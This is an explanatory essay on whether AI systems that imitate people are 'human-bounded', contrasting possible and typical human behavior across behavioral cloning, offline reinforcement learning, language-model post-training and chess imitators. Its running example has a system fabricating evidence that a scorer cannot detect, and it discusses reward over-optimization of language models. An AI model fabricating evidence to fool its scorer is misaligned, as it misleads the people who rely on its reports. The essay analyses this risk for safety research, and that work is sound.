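# What "human-bounded" should mean for an AI that imitates people: possible human behavior or typical human behavior

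## What does it mean to call an imitating AI "human-bounded"?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, defines as the search for a policy (a rule that assigns actions to situations) through observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. Those agents can be other machines. When they are people, writers on AI safety sometimes call the resulting system "human-bounded", on the idea that a system that copies what people do is limited by what people do. The AI company Conjecture's plan for "cognitive emulation", meaning systems that reason the way people do, rests on a related hope.

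Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did so would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. The first premise is about something no person has ever done, and the second is about something few people would do. "Human-bounded" can express either idea, and the difference starts to matter once a developer trains an imitator on a selected part of human behavior.

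### From demonstrations to a distribution

The simplest method is behavioral cloning. Developers record situations and the action that a demonstrator (a person whose behavior the system learns to copy) took in each. Given a situation, the model assigns a probability to each possible action, and training makes the recorded actions more probable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, describes a version in which training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. This is the average of −log π(a | s) over all the recordings, where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s.

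A model does best on that formula by matching how often people made each choice. Suppose 70 of 100 demonstrators turned left at a junction and 30 turned right. A model that gives "left" the probability q gets an average penalty of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, and its minimum is 0.61, at q = 0.7. At q = 1 the penalty is infinite, because the model has given zero probability to something that 30 people did.

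An imitator is a system trained to fit the human distribution h(a | s), which is the probability that a person from a stated population takes action a in situation s. It acts by sampling an action at random from its own probabilities π(a | s), so if 70% of people turn left, it turns left about 70 times in 100. Sampling keeps it to things that people did. If some drivers passed an obstacle on the left and others passed it on the right, a robot car that instead learned their average steering angle would steer into the obstacle, which none of the drivers did. *Physical AI* treats this averaging of distinct strategies as an error separate from a poor fit to the recorded actions.

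Large language models start out the same way, with text in place of steering. During pretraining a model processes an enormous body of mostly human-written text and learns to predict what comes next. As *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of making AI safe, describes the process, the observation that the next letter is "a" turns directly into a tendency to output "a", with no wish to imitate anywhere in the machinery. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, spell out where this leads. Minimizing the prediction penalty amounts to minimizing the KL divergence (the average log ratio between two distributions) of the model from human text. With representative data and complete training, the model's distribution would approach the human one. They treat the human distribution as a mixture, which in the notation used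 here is

h(a | s) = Σ P(z | s) h(a | s, z), summed over z,

where z stands for a particular writer in a particular state of mind. A sample from a well-fitted model is then a lottery in two steps: pick a plausible writer, then pick what that writer would put on the page.

### The support reading and the typicality reading

Suppose 1,000 people each write a report on the same question. Of these reports, 990 are ordinary, 9 are excellent and honest, and 1 looks excellent because its author fabricated the evidence. These numbers, invented for easy arithmetic, give h(ordinary) = 0.990, h(excellent and honest) = 0.009 and h(fabricated) = 0.001.

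An imitator that has learned these frequencies exactly still fabricates once in a thousand requests on average, and the chance that it fabricates at least once in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Would a system that fabricates every report it writes be human-bounded?

The support of a distribution is the set of actions with nonzero probability. On the support reading, "human-bounded" means that the system does only what some human might do, that is, π(a | s) > 0 only where h(a | s) > 0. One of the 1,000 people fabricated a report, so h(fabricated) is above zero and the system that always fabricates passes. It would still pass if the true rate of fabrication among people were one in a billion.

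On the typicality reading, "human-bounded" means that the system does things about as often as humans do them: π(a | s) ≈ h(a | s) for every action a. The fabricating system fails by any reasonable standard of "about", since it does something 1,000 times as often as people do. Making the standard precise requires choosing a measure of distance and a tolerance. If π matches h exactly, the system also stays within the human support. An approximate match doesn't guarantee this, because a system could match human frequencies to within a tenth of a percent and still assign that tenth of a percent to acts that nobody would ever commit.

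Typicality is a property of many outputs together. One fabricated report from a machine is compatible with perfect imitation, but a perfect imitator would fabricate two in a row, on separate requests, only one time in a million. Under the typicality reading, a machine's actions should also vary as people's do, rather than always being the most usual ones. Kang and colleagues make this point about a result in which judges comparing a GPT model's replies with real people's took the model for the human 70% of the time. They observe that a model trying to fool such judges should always give the single most human-seeming reply, whereas real people vary, so each reply may pass for human even if the whole set does not.

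The tail of a distribution is its rare end, which here contains ten of the thousand reports. Rarity doesn't indicate quality, since the tail includes both the nine best reports and the worst deception. A tail can also consist of rare actions or of rare people. The 0.001 rate of fabrication could come from one writer in 1,000 who always fabricates, or from 1,000 writers who each fabricate one report in a thousand. An imitator of either population would be equally likely to fabricate a single report. Over ten reports in one consistent voice, an imitator of the first population would fabricate all ten or none, while an imitator of the second would occasionally fabricate one.

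A system can stay inside human support, doing only what people sometimes do, and still drift far from typical behavior, even if nobody designed it to misbehave. In an example from Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. A robot that has to copy the person needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. If its developers ask it to maximize the chance of doing the same thing as the person, its best policy is to fail every time, twenty times as often as the person does, because failing matches the person in 5% of trials and slow stacking matches in none.

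### Which humans?

Either reading of "human-bounded" is incomplete until someone specifies the reference class, meaning which people, in which situation, with how much time and which tools. If the thousand reports come from an agency whose auditors check every source, and nobody there ever fabricates, a system that fabricates even once fails the support reading. If they come from a business that sells fake research, and 400 of them are fraudulent, a system that fabricates four times in ten is typical of that population.

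Whether a behavior counts as human depends on the time people take and the tools they use as much as on their character. The block-stacking robot looked inhuman because it was compared with a person who worked in three seconds. If the demonstrators included a few patient people who took ten, slow stacking would be in the support of the human distribution. Similarly, an accountant with a spreadsheet can do things in a minute that no accountant can do unaided. A claim that a system is human-bounded can therefore become true or false without any change in the system, because it depends on which people the system is compared with.

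The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* is one of the few proposals that name their reference class. It suggests putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they type. The system treats the keystrokes as actions and learns the policy of the group, who "can be happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions". One reader objected that humans, and hence imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. A separate worry was that modeling people in full detail would take too many resources. The reply was that the imitator has to model people only in the scenarios they will actually face. For example, a household asked whether a video shows anything fishy need not reveal how it would run an espionage service. This reduces the resources needed, but it also makes the safety claim depend on the recorded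 situations matching the later ones. The post's hope was to run very many such imitations, at speeds much faster than human thought, to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, and no household has been in that position.

For a language model, the reference class is whoever wrote the training text. Kang and colleagues call the training collections poorly characterized and leave open which populations they over- or under-represent. *Foom & Doom 2* points out that much of the training data is fiction or data dumps, and Kang and colleagues add that text records people's accounts of their actions rather than the actions themselves. A novelist can write a convincing poisoner without poisoning anyone, and the poisoner's lines are still part of the distribution that the model learns. So a base model (the product of pretraining alone) is at best bounded by what people might write, which is a much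 looser bound than what they might do.

### How far current systems are imitators

Christiano's *How common is imitation?* (2016) described imitation as a dominant way of training machines. Object-recognition systems copied human labelers, and translation systems copied human translators. The most salient exception was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its outputs. It has since become a standard stage of development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers collect and filter data, pretrain a base model, and then refine it in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning with rewards from human preferences or from automatic checks on mathematics and code. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve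 their reasoning.

Few systems in use are pure imitators, though most contain one. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents penalized for straying from a "base policy" that only predicts. *Foom & Doom 2* gives a rough picture of the later training stages, guessing that a model might produce a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On that picture, post-training mostly favors some patterns from pretraining over others and creates few new ones, though the essay warns that this may fail as reinforcement learning grows. If the figures are near the truth, post-training keeps the system inside the human support while making one behavior 300 times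 as common. The system can then be human-bounded on the support reading and far from it on the typicality reading. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) also frames the effect of reinforcement learning as a change in how common a model's traits are.

Reinforcement learning already uses a considerable share of computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports on one development pipeline, in which reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. But computing time is a poor measure of how far a model is from human behavior, because much of it goes into generating attempts and comparatively little into changing the model.

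Psychology experiments give more direct evidence. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predicted each response from 208,021 participants. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These differences are small by the usual conventions, but the gap is growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. The post-trained models' greater determinism did not explain the whole gap.

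Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in conversation. Their score reaches 1 when machine and human text are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of dialogue, and the instruction-tuned versions scored well below that. Neither study is much evidence about rare behavior, because a model could fabricate evidence at ten times the human rate of one in a thousand and barely change an average over thousands of ordinary replies.

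### Why developers filter

People depart from plain imitation because a plain imitator is only as good, on average, as its demonstrators. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that behavioral cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally and then fits that expert's behavior on average, so an imitator of middling people produces middling work. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* says that, in general, nobody intends the system to outperform the expert. With the thousand reports, a customer of the exact imitator gets an ordinary report 99% of the time and waits about 111 requests, on average, for an excellent honest one. Even *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), whose main concern is safety, proposes a cautious agent that could do better than the human mentor it learns from. The paper grants that an imitator should mostly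 act only as the mentor would, but says the key value of its own design is that the agent will likely outperform some mentors significantly.

Two easy remedies still train the AI to imitate people but change how it uses the examples. Filtering trains it on only the best-scoring examples, while reweighting trains it on all of them but counts the better-scoring ones more. Every example still comes from a person, so the result can still be called "human-bounded". But whoever scores the reports sees only how good they look, and the fabricated report looks as good as the nine honest ones, so selecting for excellence makes fabrication more common too.

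## What does "some human might do it" rule out?

A system trained on filtered examples can still pass the support reading, which for an act x requires only that

if h(x) = 0, then π(x) = 0.

The condition excludes almost nothing. Suppose one person in the population hits the keys of a 30-key keyboard at random. That person types any given string of 100 characters with probability (1/30)^100, or about 10^-148. This is above zero, so every such string is in the support of h. If one of those strings is the password to a stranger's bank account, a system that typed it correctly every time would satisfy the condition. So would a machine that beats every grandmaster at chess, because a beginner who picks at random among about 30 legal moves each turn has roughly a 10^-59 chance of matching its next 40 moves.

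A language model also rarely gives a text zero probability. Its output layer is normally a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, and an exponential is never zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, every finite text therefore has a positive probability, unless the developers block certain tokens (the word fragments that the model outputs one at a time) or sample only from the likeliest ones. For text, then, the condition excludes very little, because it compares two distributions that both give almost every text a positive probability. It still excludes what is physically impossible for people, such as lifting a truck or typing a thousand pages in a second.

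### Setting a minimum probability

One fix is for the developer to pick a threshold ε and let the system do x only if h(x) > ε, which rules out very unlikely behavior. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) wrote the condition this way for machines that learn from recorded behavior, in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. Among the thousand reports, h(excellent and honest) was 0.009 and h(fabricated) was 0.001, so a threshold of 0.005 bans fabrication and permits honest excellence. A threshold of 0.0005 permits both, and 0.01 bans both. A threshold can ban only fabrication here because fabricated reports happen to be rarer than excellent honest ones.

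The threshold can't apply to whole texts. If each word of a 500-word report had a one-in-ten chance given the words before it, the whole report would have a probability of 10^-500, far below that of the random typist's string. Any threshold that excluded random typing would also exclude ordinary reports of that length.

Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the threshold to a kind of outcome. Their models answer questions that a program can check. For each question, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the correct responses and compare the total with ε. The figure of 0.001 for fabrication is also a total, because fabricated reports can differ from one another. But someone has to define the kinds of outcome, and the same document can pass or fail depending on how it is described. "Writes a report" has a probability of 1, while "fabricates evidence" might have a probability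 of 0.001 and "fabricates a survey of dentists" a probability of 0.000001.

A developer could instead apply the threshold to single steps, such as the next word. A minimum probability of 1% per word would rule out most surnames, even though ordinary letters need them. It would also allow absurd sequences. If a writer picks a word with a 2% probability 100 times in a row, every word meets the minimum, although the whole sequence has a probability of about 10^-170.

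The right size for ε depends on how often the system will act. An act with a one-in-a-billion chance per run will almost certainly occur over ten billion runs, though the risk is negligible over a thousand. The number of attempts also matters in training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzles by reinforcement learning, with attempts arranged in groups. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which the action would win. About 35 winning groups gave even odds of learning it, though that number shifted with the learning rate and model size. If that figure carried over, an action that people take once in a thousand tries, and that wins whenever it appears, would need about 3,500 groups of ten attempts to have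 an even chance of being learned. *MInTRL* (2026) adds that the threshold for seeing a response within a limited number of samples can differ from the threshold for training on it. A behavior too rare to show up in testing may still be common enough for training to amplify.

### Counting only what people have been observed to do

Instead of using probabilities, the developer could let the system do x only if a record contains someone doing x. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a sample constraint. It rules out the random typist who happens to type the right password, because nobody has ever been seen doing that.

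If an act counts as human-bounded whenever it appears in a record of human behavior, the result depends on how many people the record covers. An act that one person in 1,000 commits has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a record of 100 people and a 63% chance in a record of 1,000, and it is almost certain to appear in a record of 10,000. A developer who collects data on more people therefore loosens the bound on the system, even though people's behavior has not changed.

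The test is also too strict, because most useful acts are slightly new. Nobody has previously written the exact email that a user needs today. Mao and colleagues note that methods of this type do badly when the record contains few good actions, since the system can't go beyond what was recorded. Their own proposal allows any action within a set distance of a recorded one. That makes sense for a steering angle, since a turn half a degree different from a driver's is nearly the same act. They prove that with enough data these neighborhoods approximate the true support, but halving the distance multiplies the data required by at least 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the action. For a robot arm with six joints, that is a factor of at least 64.

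Text has no such obvious distance, since "pay the supplier" and "do not pay the supplier" are two words apart but mean opposite things. Nobody has a complete list of possible human texts to check against. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), a study of language models that fill in masked text, used a held-out collection of web pages as a stand-in for the support of natural language. In an artificial language whose rules were fully known, the models learned which strings were possible before they learned how common each was. During training, an imitator may therefore come close to satisfying the support reading well before it satisfies the typicality reading.

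### Counting whatever some person could do

A third option is to ask whether some actual person could do x on purpose. This excludes cracking the password and playing superhuman chess, because a person could do either only by luck.

What a person can do depends on time, tools and help. One translator could not produce an encyclopedia in a week, but might in thirty years, and a thousand translators might manage it in a month. No unaided person beats the best chess programs, but anyone can draw against one by copying the moves of another program. If the permitted tools include the AI system itself, the test rules out nothing the system does, because a person could do the same thing by using it.

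Whether a model or a person "could" solve a problem also depends on how many attempts they get. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that a base model solved 12% of them in one attempt and all of them within 2,048 attempts.

A test of what people could do also doesn't account for what they are inclined to do. Most adults could set fire to a neighbor's house, but very few ever do. The test doesn't rule out any crime that an ordinary person could commit, even if no one in the population wants to commit it.

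### Sequences that nobody would carry out

A rule that is sensible for single acts can still fail for a trajectory, which is a whole sequence of actions. For example, an office might have two clerks who pay suppliers. Clerk A updates a supplier's bank details whenever an email asks for it, but telephones every supplier before paying. Clerk B never telephones, but also never changes bank details because of an email. Each is safe against a fraudster who emails new bank details.

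Suppose an imitator is trained on both clerks and sees only the current screen. At the email screen, it copies A half the time and changes the details. At the payment screen, which looks the same in both clerks' records, it copies B half the time and pays without calling. It therefore pays the fraudster in 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of cases, which neither clerk ever does, even though each step it takes is one that a clerk takes.

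In this example, the problem would disappear if the imitator could see the whole history. Only clerk A faces a payment whose details came from an email, and clerk A always telephones, so an exact imitator would telephone too. A rule about single steps protects against such combinations only if "the situation" includes everything that happened before.

*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines stitching as combining parts of different trajectories into ones that are not in the data. It notes that many algorithms do this through the Bellman backup, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. That next action may come from a different demonstrator. If the office rewarded speed, such an algorithm would learn to take both shortcuts every time. Reinforcement learning researchers usually want stitching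 because it lets a system outdo everyone it learned from.

### The case for support: learning from poor demonstrators

The support reading makes the most sense in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to earn reward from a fixed record of behavior and can't try anything out. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but can't let a program experiment on patients.

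The difficulty comes from the Bellman backup, which takes the maximum of the estimated values of the possible actions. Suppose 100 actions are possible in some situation and the record covers five. The estimates for the other 95 are guesses, and the maximum tends to select the most overoptimistic one. The error then spreads to the estimates for earlier situations. A system that could act would try the overrated action and learn that its estimate was too high. Kumar and colleagues showed this overestimation in a simulated running robot trained on an expert's record. The algorithm predicted very large rewards when the actual rewards were negative, and more data did not help.

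Earlier methods avoided untested actions by keeping the system close to the demonstrators' distribution. Kumar and colleagues objected that if the demonstrators act almost at random, so will the system, even when the recorded data are enough to identify better actions. Suppose a corridor has ten junctions, and 10% of demonstrators turn the right way at each. An exact imitator would get through about once in ten billion tries. A system that only has to stay within the support, meaning the actions that demonstrators sometimes took, can learn from the data which turns lead toward the exit and take them every time.

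Lowering their threshold ε admits more actions, and so better strategies, but it also admits actions with too little data for reliable estimates. Their method, BEAR, enforced the constraint only roughly, by comparing a few of the system's actions with a few recorded ones. With such small samples, the statistic it used is barely sensitive to how often each action occurs.

In the experiments, the demonstrators were programs controlling simulated walking and running bodies, and they ranged from random to partly trained to nearly optimal. On a million steps from partly trained controllers, BEAR beat both an unconstrained learner and an earlier constrained method, BCQ, by large margins. BCQ did about as well as plain imitation. BEAR also learned from both random and nearly optimal data, and none of the methods plotted beside it did both. When Kumar and colleagues replaced their statistic with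 a KL limit, which restricts how far the frequencies can move, the results held up on optimal data but got worse on medium-quality data. These were averages over five runs on a few simulated tasks, and BEAR's performance sometimes decayed in long training. Still, the comparison fits the argument, since the KL limit did more harm when the demonstrators were less worth imitating.

In an extreme case from job scheduling, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, trained a system on randomly generated factory schedules. It did better than systems trained on the output of stronger methods, because the random data covered more of the possible choices. Random data is the weakest source on the usual benchmarks, and they attribute its success here to the exact reward at each step of scheduling and the equal number of steps in every schedule.

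All of this work excludes actions outside the support because nobody knows their results. The constraint doesn't require the permitted actions to be common or decent, and the argument for it depends on the recorded rewards being right.

### Support constraints since 2025

Mao and colleagues turned the objection to distribution matching into a bound. If the KL divergence between the system and its demonstrators is at most 2ε, the system's expected total reward exceeds theirs by at most

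2R√ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward for one step and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. They count this as a defect, because even a record that contains perfect behavior can't lift the system far above mediocre demonstrators. But the bound holds for any reward between 0 and R, and so also for a count of harms. A limit on KL divergence therefore limits how much more harm than its demonstrators the system can do, which a support constraint does not. The protection is weak over long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.000025.

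Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put the competing constraints on one dial. With the dial at p, the best policy is

π(a | s) ∝ h(a | s)^p · exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where Q is the estimated value of the action and α sets how strongly value counts. At p = 0 only the support of h matters, p = 1 corresponds to a KL limit, and larger values approach plain imitation.

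The thousand reports illustrate the dial's effect if we treat each kind of report as a single action and suppose that the scorer, which can't detect fabrication, makes the exponential factor 1,000 times larger for any report that looks excellent.

| Source of the reports | Ordinary | Excellent and honest | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Support only (p = 0) | 0.05% | 49.98% | 49.98% |
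| KL limit (p = 1) | 9.0% | 81.9% | 9.1% |
| Nearer to imitation (p = 2) | 92.3% | 7.6% | 0.09% |

At p = 0, the formula no longer depends on the human frequencies, so the nine-to-one advantage of honest writers over fabricators disappears. Only those frequencies favor honest outputs over fabricated ones that score equally well.

Recent evidence on performance no longer favors pure support constraints. Han and colleagues let their algorithm adjust the balance between imitation and support during training, and it beat fixed settings for all three types of constraint on six datasets. It typically moved toward imitation early, when value estimates were poor, and toward support later. In their wider comparison, SPOT, a support-constrained method, totals 773 points over nine walking and running datasets, against 693 for IQL, which learns only from recorded actions. But on two datasets from a simulated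 kitchen, SPOT scores 0 and IQL 99.

The constraint is still hard to enforce. *LASER* (2026) notes that penalties on the distance between the system and its demonstrators may fail to block actions outside the support, or may prevent improvement, depending on the distance measure. *ReFORM* (2026) proves that a KL limit is stricter than a support constraint. Its method trains a generator to turn random noise from a bounded region into actions like the demonstrators'. Reinforcement learning can then only choose which noise to feed in, so the output stays within the generator's range, which is a learned estimate of the support.

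Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, applied the idea to language models. A reward model trained on comparisons between responses scored the outputs, and the support was that of the reward model's training data. The reward model picked the better of two responses 75.91% of the time when every token was within that support and 58.10% of the time otherwise, compared with 50% for guessing. When unsupported tokens were penalized, quality, as judged by a larger model standing in for human judges, kept rising even after the system had moved further from its starting point than a KL penalty could safely allow. The method does nothing about a response that is well within the support and still fools the reward model, as a fabricated report might.

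Ordinary reinforcement learning on language models seems to stay mostly within practical support even without such a constraint, though *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes researchers as divided on this. Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on about 3,400 questions, with at least a thousand attempts at each. The trained version solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but no longer solved 175 that the original had. An earlier version of the trained model, trained the same way, raised first-attempt success on the graph-coloring puzzles from 12% to 96%.

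## What would it take for an imitator to behave like a typical human?

A system whose success rate on a puzzle rises from 12% to 96% may still do only what it sometimes did before, but more often. The typicality reading concerns how often a system does things. In ordinary speech, "typical" is used more loosely to mean the most likely action, the average, the kind of whole sequence people usually produce, or what a sensible person would do, and these often conflict.

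### Four meanings of "typical"

Suppose a pharmacist fills 100 prescriptions a day and double-checks each one with 90% probability, independently of the rest. Her most likely action each time is to double-check, so a system that always copies her most likely action double-checks all 100.

Her average is 90 checks a day. Averages describe totals well, but the average of several choices may be a choice nobody makes, like the steering angle that steers the robot car into the obstacle.

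Information theory, the mathematics of encoding messages, defines typicality for whole sequences. A source's typical set contains the sequences that are about as probable as one should expect from that source. For the pharmacist, these are days with roughly ten missed checks. An exact imitator would almost always produce such a day, so this definition comes closest to the typicality reading.

Courts often use the standard of the reasonable person, who acts as a sensible and careful person would in the circumstances. If skipping a check is careless, the reasonable pharmacist doesn't skip it, no matter how many of her colleagues do.

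### The likeliest sequence is not a typical one

The probabilities for the pharmacist's day are the same as for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has a probability of about 8 × 10^-15, which is 3.5 billion times smaller. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is 13%. The chance of getting between 85 and 95 heads is 94%. Someone who saw 100 heads would be right to doubt that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, even though no other sequence was more likely.

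The formal definition uses a sequence's surprise per step, which is −(1/n) log₂ h(x) for a sequence x of n steps. The entropy H is the average surprise per step, and the typical set contains the sequences whose surprise is within a chosen tolerance of H. For this coin, H is 0.47 bits per toss, while 100 heads in a row has a surprise of 0.15. With a tolerance of 0.16, the typical set for 100 tosses is exactly the sequences with 85 to 95 heads. The typical set's share of the probability grows as sequences get longer. At 1,000 tosses, the chance of a sequence falling outside it is less than 1 in 100,000.

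A system that always takes the most common human step therefore doesn't behave like a person over a whole day. It double-checks all 100 prescriptions every day, which the pharmacist would do about one day in 38,000. The system is also better than she is in this case, because her rare actions are lapses.

Rare actions can also be precautions. Suppose a pharmacist calls the doctor for 3% of prescriptions, for reasons the system can't see. She makes at least one call on 95% of days, but the system never calls because it always takes the most common action. If most pharmacists share a bad habit, the system repeats it every time. Always taking the most common action improves on people only where their mistakes are rarer than their good choices.

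Language models have a setting for this, called temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and this is the only setting at which a well-trained imitator keeps human frequencies. At τ = 0.5 the pharmacist's 90% becomes about 99%, and as τ approaches zero, the probability that the system takes the most likely option approaches 100%.

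### Evidence from chess

Chess is a useful test because researchers can compare an imitator's individual moves with people's moves and also measure how well it plays whole games. Lichess, a free chess website, rates players based on their wins and losses. In 2020 the mean rating was 1525, and about 5% of players were rated below 1000.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents nine models, called Maia, trained to predict human chess moves. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. A model takes the position and each side's last six moves as input and plays the move it predicts a person would most likely make, without calculating ahead. Letting it calculate ahead made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

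They tested the models on about 500,000 positions per rating band, leaving out openings and moves made with under 30 seconds left. The five models with reported peak scores matched the human move 51% to 53% of the time at best, and each did best on players near its own level. Versions of the strong chess program Stockfish that could look only a few moves ahead matched it 33% to 41% of the time. This limit makes Stockfish play worse, but every version still predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. A program can therefore lose as often as a weak player without making the same moves.

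Weak chess players also have their own style of play. According to the University of Toronto (2020) page on Maia, no model could have learned to predict them specifically if they were just strong players who blundered at random. When a player made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time.

Yet Maia plays better than the people it copies. *ChessArena* (2025), which tests language models at chess with Maia as an opponent, puts the version trained on 1100-rated players at about 1600 on real chess sites.

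Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95%, so this model would easily beat the players whose moves it predicts best. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that playing it is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes average out.

Maia plays the move it predicts is most common, which corrects only the mistakes that players don't share. If 60% of players find the right move and the other 40% make twenty different mistakes, Maia always plays the right move, but if 60% make the same mistake, Maia always makes it too. Anderson and colleagues show a position in which the models predict a tempting but wrong pawn move for players rated up to about 1500. The rating gap between Maia and the players it imitates may also have other causes, since a program doesn't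 get tired or panic when its clock runs down.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect directly by varying the temperature. They trained models on Lichess games with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given only the written moves and the result, not a board, the rules or the ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, and lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached roughly 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

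Zhang and colleagues also prove that plain sampling can't produce this gain under their assumptions. An exact imitator of several experts performs at their average level, which can't exceed the best expert's. If three doctors get 70%, 80% and 90% of diagnoses right, a system that copies one of them at random each time gets 80%. Always choosing the most likely answer can do better than all three. Suppose one chess player is perfect in openings, another is perfect in endgames, and both move at random otherwise. In an endgame with 30 legal moves, an imitator that copies each player half the time plays the best move about 52% of the time and each other move less than 2% of the time. Always choosing the most likely move therefore gives perfect play in both phases, which neither player achieves alone.

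The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, an exact imitator might outperform the best expert it imitates. Written text violates the assumption, because cardiologists write most of the detailed answers about hearts and tax lawyers write most of those about tax. So a language model could match the usual human answer to each question and still know more than any one person.

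The gain in chess came from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed to improve because its players' mistakes were less varied. They found less variety of moves in its data, though they could measure this only in common positions, which are mostly openings and endgames. They also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond a human expert.

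Researchers have since broadened the predictions. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine models with one, trained on 169 million games, that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) added predictions of how long people think and when they resign. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, whose data run to July 2025 and give every skill level equal weight. The equal weighting needn't distort predictions for any one level, because the model also receives the ratings as input. Maia Chess, the project's website, offers an opponent at any level from 600 to 2600. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia's moves show most of the human biases it tested for, but not a reluctance to move pieces backward.

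These projects mostly judge a model by how often it matches the move a person played, which favors untypical play. If people play one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that always picks the first is right 60% of the time, while a model that chooses between them in the same proportions as people is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Sampling moves doesn't automatically give human-level play either. If a model gives 2% of its probability to absurd moves that no person would make, it has a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. *Amadeus* (2026) generated 1.12 million games per method between models of particular players, sampling each move from the five most likely and adjusting the probabilities until the models played at a strength comparable to people's. This adjustment made the players harder to tell apart, so the models became somewhat less accurate about how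 individual people play.

### How long a judge would need

Typicality can also mean that a judge can't tell the system's output from a person's. Suppose the judge sees one sample, which is equally likely to come from either. The best possible judge is right with probability 1/2 + d/2. Here d is the total variation distance between the system's distribution π and the human distribution h, which is half the sum of |π(a) − h(a)| over all actions a. If the two distributions are identical, d is 0 and the judge can only guess.

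If people fabricate one report in 1,000 and a system fabricates one in 100, d is 0.009. Even a judge who recognizes every fabrication identifies the source correctly only 50.45% of the time after reading one report. The average evidence per report from the system is its KL divergence from people, about 0.014 in natural logarithms, so the judge needs about 330 reports on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the system fabricates two reports in 1,000 instead, the judge needs about 12,000. The system that double-checks every prescription is much easier to tell from the pharmacist, because 44 double-checks in a row are enough for the same odds.

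A claim that a system is indistinguishable from people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the number of samples and the judge. A judge who can't recognize fabrication would never distinguish either system from a person, no matter how many reports he read.

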